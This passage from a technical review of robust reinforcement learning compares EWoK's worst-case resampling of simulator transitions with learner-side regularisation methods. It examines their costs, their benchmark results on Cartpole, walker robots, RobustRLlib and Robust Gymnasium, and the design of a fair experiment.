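| Cartpole | Double DQN | 15 | 0.1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cartpole | PPO | 15 | 0.2 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Walker tasks | SAC | 10 | 0.2 | 5 hours | 6 hours |
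| Walker tasks | TD3 | 10 | 0.2 | 6 hours | 7 hours |

The increase is small because these simulators are fast and most of the time goes into training the neural networks. A walker run has a million steps, so ten draws per step add about nine million simulator steps. If these account for the extra hour, each takes about 0.4 milliseconds, though this estimate is rough because the times are rounded.

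With a slow simulator that takes 0.1 seconds per step, a million steps would take 28 hours and ten million would take more than 11 days. Running the draws in parallel would shorten this but wouldn't reduce the total amount of computation.

Some simulators allow a version that needs less computation. In the Cartpole experiments, the simulator adds noise after the physics calculation, so an engineer could run the physics once and add 15 different noise values to the result. This doesn't work for the walker, because its noise changes the action and therefore the physics calculation.

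Domain randomisation adds almost nothing to the time of a single run, but it may need more runs. In the Cartpole experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a separate domain-randomised agent for each physical parameter they planned to change (cart mass, pole mass, pole length and gravity), whereas they trained EWoK once and tested the same policy on all four. Domain randomisation could also cover all four parameters in a single run, but the engineer would have to choose a range for each.

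### Does EWoK work with any learner?

Wang and colleagues say that EWoK can be added to any non-robust algorithm. Their experiments support this for four deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but the claim needs two qualifications.

EWoK needs an estimate of each next state's value to decide which one to keep. DQN, PPO, SAC and TD3 have such an estimate or can compute it from Q. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, learns directly from the returns of whole episodes and has no value function. Evolutionary methods, which make random changes to a policy and keep those that score well, usually don't have one either. An engineer could train a value network just for the resampling, but EWoK would then no longer be a pure add-on.

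Good value estimates matter too, because the adversary depends on them as well as the learner. Changing the learner can also require a new temperature. On Cartpole, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of κ = 0.1 with double DQN and 0.2 with PPO, with the same simulator and number of draws.

The second qualification applies to DQN, SAC and TD3, which are *off-policy* learners, meaning they can learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy chose. They store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This is safe in an ordinary simulator because the transition kernel doesn't depend on the policy, so an old transition is as good a sample of the kernel as a new one. With EWoK, the kernel depends on the value function at the time of the draw, so the buffer mixes transitions from many different kernels, most of them out of date.

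In the EWoK experiments, SAC and TD3 had buffers large enough to hold every transition from the run, so they could still train on one from the first steps almost a million steps later. PPO, which is *on-policy*, collected 32 steps at a time, trained on them and then discarded them, so its data were never more than 32 steps old.

In the three-state example, suppose a fifth of the stored transitions were generated when the value estimates were uninformative and EWoK chose next states at random. If the rest come from the correct worst-case kernel, the average next-state value in the buffer is 5.74 instead of 5.13. At a fixed radius, outdated values can only make the adversary milder, because the current worst-case kernel already gives the lowest possible average. EWoK's fixed temperature allows exceptions, because an old value function with larger gaps between states would have led to a larger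 effective radius.

This argument is not a measured result, since Wang and colleagues did not test how much old transitions matter. A simple test would be to train SAC with several buffer sizes, with and without EWoK, and see whether a smaller buffer helps more with EWoK than without it.

An engineer could also store all N next states and choose among them again each time the learner uses the transition. For the walker, storing ten next states instead of one would increase the memory they take up from about 96 MB to 960 MB, assuming 4 bytes per number. Choosing again would update the targets, but the states the agent visited would still reflect the old choices.

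Jiao and Li's two-stage delay also relies on old value estimates, but it uses the same old value function to choose the state and compute the target. With a replay buffer, EWoK chooses the state using old values, but the target uses current ones.

### Resampling in a learned world model

Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining EWoK with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens after each action. The model could supply as many next states as needed, so EWoK could use logged data or data from a physical robot. The worst-case episodes would take place entirely inside the model, since nobody can move the real robot to the state EWoK chooses.

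This would replace the access problem with a modelling problem, because the model must predict a realistic spread of next states, not just the most likely one. *FaST* (2026), a method for generating synthetic training data, shows why this can be difficult. The paper notes that the simulators behind D4RL's robot datasets are almost deterministic, so the method averages the predictions of several trained networks into a single next state. This is sensible for accuracy, but it would leave EWoK with no alternative next states to choose from.

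Keeping the networks' predictions separate would give EWoK several predictions to choose from, but they would differ mostly because of the networks' errors. As with Lin and colleagues' minimum over learned models, this might make the policy cautious where data are scarce, but it would not correspond to a KL ball around the real kernel.

Wang and colleagues hope that EWoK might reduce the effect of errors that build up over many predicted steps. It could instead increase that effect, because each step would continue from a state that EWoK chose for its low value, and the model may have seen few such states in training.

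No published work up to late 2026 seems to have tested EWoK's resampling inside a learned world model. Other methods use parts of the idea. Distributionally robust SAC weights next states from a generative model, but only in the learning target. RAMBO retrains its world model to be pessimistic.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) presents WM-PPO, which has most of the components needed to simulate worst-case transitions. A world model predicts the next observation for several possible actions, and PPO's critic estimates the value of each prediction. The learner uses these values to compare the actions, which is meant to improve PPO, not to make it robust. To adapt the method, an engineer would draw several next states for one action and continue from a low-valued one. WM-PPO also checks its predictions against real outcomes from small branching rollouts,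 so it currently needs a simulator that can try different actions from the same state.

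## What have experiments shown?

In published experiments, both kinds of method usually beat a standard learner when the physics changes. Which kind is better is still unclear, because no experiment published up to late 2026 seems to have tested EWoK and a regularisation method designed for changed transitions on the same base learner.

### EWoK on the cliff edge

Wang and colleagues first tested EWoK on Cliff Walking, a grid small enough for them to compute the optimal policies exactly. The agent receives −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and −10 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. They used value iteration to find the best policy under the nominal kernel and under a worst-case kernel with a radius of 0.4. The nominal policy walks along the cliff edge despite a 4% chance of falling at each step, while the worst-case policy stays away from the edge.

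An ordinary Q-learner trained with EWoK for 20,000 episodes, with five draws per step and a temperature of 0.4. It learned a policy very close to the worst-case one, although all the next states came from the nominal simulator.

This shows that resampling can produce a robust policy, but the test is easy. With five draws per step, EWoK's adversary is much weaker than the computed worst case. In the standard grid, the edge is ten cells long, and an agent that walks its whole length avoids a fall 66% of the time in the nominal simulator, 13% of the time against the strongest adversary that five draws allow, and 2% of the time in the worst case. The edge is a bad route under either adversary, so the agent can learn the right policy even if the adversary is much weaker than the engineer intended.

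### Cartpole and the walking robot

The larger experiments used Cartpole, with double DQN and PPO as base learners, and three tasks for a simulated two-legged walker (standing, walking and running), with SAC and TD3. Wang and colleagues trained every EWoK agent in the nominal environment, then changed one property of the environment at a time.

| Environment | Property | Value in training | Range in testing |
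|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Standard deviation of the noise in cart position | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Cartpole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.15 to 3.0 |
| Cartpole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 5.0 |
| Cartpole | Cart mass | 1 | 0.25 to 5.0 |
| Cartpole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.1 to 30 |
| Walker | Mean of the action noise | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
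| Walker | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |

They repeated the training 40 times with double DQN, 20 times with PPO, 10 times with SAC and 5 times with TD3, and ran each finished policy for 30 episodes at every test setting. They report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from distorting the average, but with TD3 it leaves only the middle two or three of the five runs.

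On Cartpole, EWoK did better than both the plain learner and domain randomisation when the test environment differed from the nominal one. Domain randomisation had an advantage, because each of its agents had trained with variation in the property being tested. The result still depends on the ranges used for randomisation.

The Cartpole result is also surprising, because the agents performed better under changed gravity and pole length even though EWoK's adversary can only nudge the cart. Training with more noise can't explain the whole gain, because domain randomisation over the noise level did worse than EWoK in the noise test.

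On the walker tasks, EWoK lost less reward than the plain learner as the mean of the action noise moved away from zero. It was also "generally" better under changes to thigh length, torso length and damping, which implies some exceptions. The trade-off was clearest in running, where EWoK's policy did worse than the plain learner's in the nominal environment but better in the changed ones. Using EWoK for this task would therefore reduce performance if the simulator were already accurate.

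Most of these changes lie outside any KL ball around the nominal kernel. Wang and colleagues chose them to show that EWoK is useful beyond the cases its theory covers. But the experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether EWoK finds the worst case inside the ball, as the theory predicts.

### Changing the temperature and the number of draws

Wang and colleagues also varied EWoK's two settings on the walker tasks and tested the policies under shifted action noise. Lowering the temperature κ improved performance in these shifted environments. On the running task, the policy trained at a high temperature scored well in the nominal environment but much lower once the noise shifted. They warn that the effect of κ depends on the environment and that setting it too low makes the policy too conservative.

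The number of draws N had a less regular effect. EWoK gained little over the plain learner with few draws, but adding more did not steadily improve the result. Wang and colleagues expected more draws to help because they give a better picture of the possible next states.

More draws don't always help, probably because at a fixed temperature they also make the adversary harsher, as in the three-state example, and past some point a harsher adversary does more harm than good. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to adjust κ for each N so that the KL divergence stays the same.

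### Why EWoK has no regularised rival in these tests

The EWoK experiments include no learner-side method. Wang and colleagues say they could not make an "apples-to-apples" comparison because existing methods for robust Markov decision processes scale poorly. They add that the twice regularised update converges only if the state space is not too large, that Kumar and colleagues had not tested their norm-ball methods in experiments, and that R-contamination is too conservative in practice. Each of these methods is also specific to one kind of learning algorithm.

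This is a fair reason for leaving them out of the walker experiments. It is a weaker reason for Cartpole, where Derman and colleagues had already trained regularised agents with neural networks, so a comparison was possible. Wang and colleagues could also have compared their method with Zhou and colleagues' double sampling, but it appeared at about the same time, and they cite it as parallel work.

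### The largest benchmark

RobustRLlib, the library that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, contains the broadest comparison so far. Its main experiment covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard. Some learn by interacting with a simulator and others from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, froze the policies and tested them in 220 changed environments, with 20 episodes in each. The tasks include walking robots, a robot hand that opens a door, mazes and a racing car. Nearly all the changes are physical, such as different gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction.

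The changes have four levels of severity, which for the walking robots are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. Scores are rescaled so that 0 is typically the result of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another strong reference.

On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Robust training helped at every level, but both groups performed worse as the changes grew.

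These averages depend on both the robust training and the quality of the base learner. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its base learner where the benchmark included one. The table gives both gains, with 95% intervals for the gain over the base learner.

| Family | Methods with a matching base learner | Gain over own base learner | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
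|---|---|---|---|
| Online, learner-centric | 3 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, environment-centric | 2 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, learner-centric | 1 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative models | 3 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The generative models beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but beat IQL, the offline algorithm they build on, by only 2.5, so most of the larger gain comes from IQL.

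For the online methods, the table gives 5.5 points for changing the learner and 6.6 for changing the environment. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear difference would not show which approach works better, because of what the methods in each group do.

### What the online comparison leaves out

Two of the three online learner-centric methods are versions of ATLA, which trains PPO together with an adversary that distorts the agent's observations. The third, RSC, alters stored transitions so that SAC does not rely on spurious correlations in training, such as one between an object's colour and its position. None of the three takes a worst case over transition kernels.

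These methods gained 5.5 points on tests of changed physics, a problem they were not designed for. Longer training may explain some of ATLA's gain. The ATLA agents trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO and 1 million for SAC. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's official settings and note that earlier work used the same numbers of steps, but they show that PPO was still improving between 1 and 2 million steps.

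The stronger version, ATLA-SA, also has a memory of the last 100 steps, while plain PPO uses only the current state. Memory can help an agent detect that its motors are weaker than usual and adjust. This advantage does not come from regularising the update against changed transitions.

SAC with domain randomisation, an environment-centric method, had a different advantage. For the walking robots, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, and the tests varied the same three properties by up to 40%. The larger changes were new to the agent, but its training used the engineer's knowledge of which properties would vary, which EWoK does not get.

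The library does not include EWoK, the norm-ball penalties, R-contamination or distributionally robust SAC. The walking robots in the benchmark have deterministic physics, so adding EWoK would first require adding noise to them, and the amount of noise would affect the result.

In a separate test on Hopper, the one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues changed one part of the task at a time. SAC with domain randomisation did best among the online methods when the dynamics changed or the robot's actions were delayed. ATLA-SA with PPO did best when the observations or the actions were distorted, although its adversary distorts only observations. They conclude that the type of change a method is designed for is a poor predictor of the types it handles well.

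Researchers also tested ATLA-SA and the strongest offline method, RORL, which smooths the policy around recorded states, by applying several changes at once to Hopper and to an arm that pushes an object. Both methods scored less than half of what they had scored in the unchanged environments. Changing the dynamics lowered scores more than any other single kind of change, which supports the focus on transition kernels but also shows that these methods are still far from handling changed dynamics.

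### The offline comparison

The offline half of RobustRLlib comes closer to a direct test because it includes both kinds of method for handling changed transitions. RFQI puts a total-variation worst case into its learning target, while RAMBO and ROMB train pessimistic models of the environment. However, the benchmark has no standard version of RFQI or RAMBO, so Chen and colleagues could not measure how much either improves on its base learner.

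The methods' settings also differ. On the two-legged walker, Chen and colleagues set the weight of RAMBO's adversarial term to zero, leaving a learned model with no adversary. They also switched off the Stackelberg term that distinguishes ROMB's updates from RAMBO's. RFQI kept the best policy found during training, as in its original implementation, while the other methods had to use the final one. Each choice may be sensible for getting a good score, but together they prevent a clean comparison between a worst-case target and a worst-case model.

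### Five versions of PPO on two robots

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of PPO on a simulated humanoid that walks and a robot arm that opens a drawer. On each robot, all five versions had the same number of training interactions (about 147 million and 157 million, respectively). They trained each version three times.

On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under physical conditions beyond those it had trained on. In all of these episodes it exceeded the safety budget, which limits how much the arm may strain against its joint limits. Another method, SPiDR, had the same success rate and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. It also trains with randomised physics, but under a safety constraint and with a penalty wherever models with different physics disagree about the next state.

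The 0% result shows why a policy should not be judged by its success rate alone. It is weak evidence against domain randomisation, because ordinary PPO has no safety constraint and so is not trained to protect the joints.

One of the five versions, RAMU, is a learner-side method for changed transitions. It generates five slightly altered versions of each next state and gives more weight to the bad ones in the targets for reward and safety cost. The experiment therefore compares a learner-side method with domain randomisation on the same base learner, but RAMU trained with a safety constraint and nominal physics, while the randomised PPO trained with varied physics and no constraint. Chen and colleagues report that only the two methods with safety constraints, and SPiDR in particular, kept both performance and safety high on both robots. The result is clearer evidence for the value of the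 constraint than for either approach to robustness.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected more than sixty tasks in an earlier benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, in which the experimenter can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. They ran four robust learners: ATLA, RSC, DBC, which learns a compact description of the state, and OMPO, which is built for changing dynamics. None of the four trains against a worst-case transition kernel, so the results are less informative about whether to simulate worst-case transitions or regularise the update.

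OMPO's performance dropped significantly when gravity and wind varied for Ant, a four-legged robot, and when torso and foot lengths varied for Hopper. These changes were present during training as well as testing, so the results measure how well an algorithm learns in a changing environment. EWoK's experiments instead measure how well a policy copes with changes that were absent from training.

In the same work, Gu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that is more relevant to environment-side training. They added random noise to the observations or actions of standard PPO agents on HalfCheetah, either in both training and testing or only in testing. As the noise grew, performance fell faster for agents that had trained without it. This fits the idea that practice under bad conditions helps, although the other agents had practised with exactly the noise they later faced.

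In another experiment, a language model chose the disturbances to a PPO agent's observations on the Ant task. These reduced the agent's performance more than uniform random noise from the same range. A test with random disturbances can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

### Other comparisons

Most other experiments compare methods of the same kind. Cui and colleagues compared distributionally robust SAC with standard learners and with RFQI, but not with any environment-side method. Wu and colleagues compared RACER with other methods that train an adversary, and Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with domain randomisation and other methods that search for bad physical parameters.

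| Experiment | Learner-side methods for changed transitions | Environment-side methods |
|---|---|---|
| EWoK | None | EWoK, domain randomisation |
| Distributionally robust SAC | KL formula, RFQI | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Double sampling, weight penalty | Domain randomisation |
| RobustRLlib, online | None | RARL, domain randomisation |
| RobustRLlib, offline | RFQI | RAMBO, ROMB and others |
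| RobustRLlib, PPO on two robots | RAMU | Domain randomisation |

In Zhou and colleagues' navigation experiment, both of their methods far outperformed domain randomisation, which is the clearest result in favour of changing the learning update. But the experiment covered one task with one kind of disturbance, and domain randomisation, unlike EWoK, does not try to produce worst-case transitions.

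Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, combines both approaches. It applies the KL formula in the learning target to next states from an ensemble of simulators, and it samples more often from the simulators in which the current policy does badly. Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperforms other robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training range. That result is for the combination, so it does not show which approach works better.

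### A fair test

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same base learner, uncertainty set and simulator budget, and would test them on environment changes not used in training or tuning. SAC is a suitable base learner because it learns from single transitions, so an experimenter can use one next state in the learning target and continue the episode from another. This separation is harder with PPO, which usually learns from sequences of several steps.

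The experiment needs a simulator with some randomness that can draw N next states from the same state and action. It would compare four versions of SAC:

| Version | Used in the learning target | Where the episode continues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | One nominal next state | The same state |
| KL formula | Worst-case average over all N draws | A nominal next state |
| Resampling in the target only | One resampled next state | A nominal next state |
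| EWoK | One resampled next state | The same resampled state |

Comparing the last two versions would show how much it helps the agent to visit the states that a worst-case environment would send it to. Comparing the KL formula with resampling in the target only would show how much performance is lost by keeping one draw instead of using them all. Without these intermediate versions, a comparison of EWoK with the KL formula would not explain why one did better than the other.

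To give EWoK the same uncertainty set as the KL formula, the experimenter can choose a radius and use the N draws to solve for the temperature at each step. The two targets then have the same average for any given set of draws. For example, if four draws are worth 10, 10, 6 and 0 and the radius is 0.1, the temperature is about 9.7. Resampling at this temperature gives an average of 4.60, the same as the KL formula, whereas the plain average is 6.5. Any remaining difference in the results must come from noise in the targets or from the states the agent visits.

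The experimenter should also store all the draws and choose among them again at each reuse. Otherwise, outdated values would affect only the resampled targets.

Every method should get the same simulator budget. If the other versions use ten draws per step, plain SAC should get ten times as many training steps, since more experience might improve it without any robust training. Domain randomisation should be tested as a fifth method with the same budget. Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts, because a method with twenty tries at its temperature has an advantage over one with two tries at its radius.

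The test should include changes the methods have not seen, both inside the uncertainty set, where the theory gives a guarantee, and outside it, which engineers usually care about more. For the walker with action noise of standard deviation 0.2, a radius of 0.1 covers a shift of up to about 0.036 in the mean of the noise on all six actions. The original EWoK tests used shifts of up to 0.3. A longer thigh or a heavier torso would be changes outside the set.

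The experimenter should tune the methods on one group of physical properties and test them on another. For instance, if domain randomisation varies gravity and motor strength during training, the final test should include damping and torso length. The experimenter should also search for the physical parameters that most lower each finished policy's score, since random tests can miss them. The results should include the nominal score and the average and worst scores under changed conditions, because a method can improve one of these while worsening another.

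The online comparison in RobustRLlib used five runs per method and found a gap of 1.1 points between the two families. If the real gap is that small and results vary as much as they did there, distinguishing it from chance would take roughly 65 runs per method.
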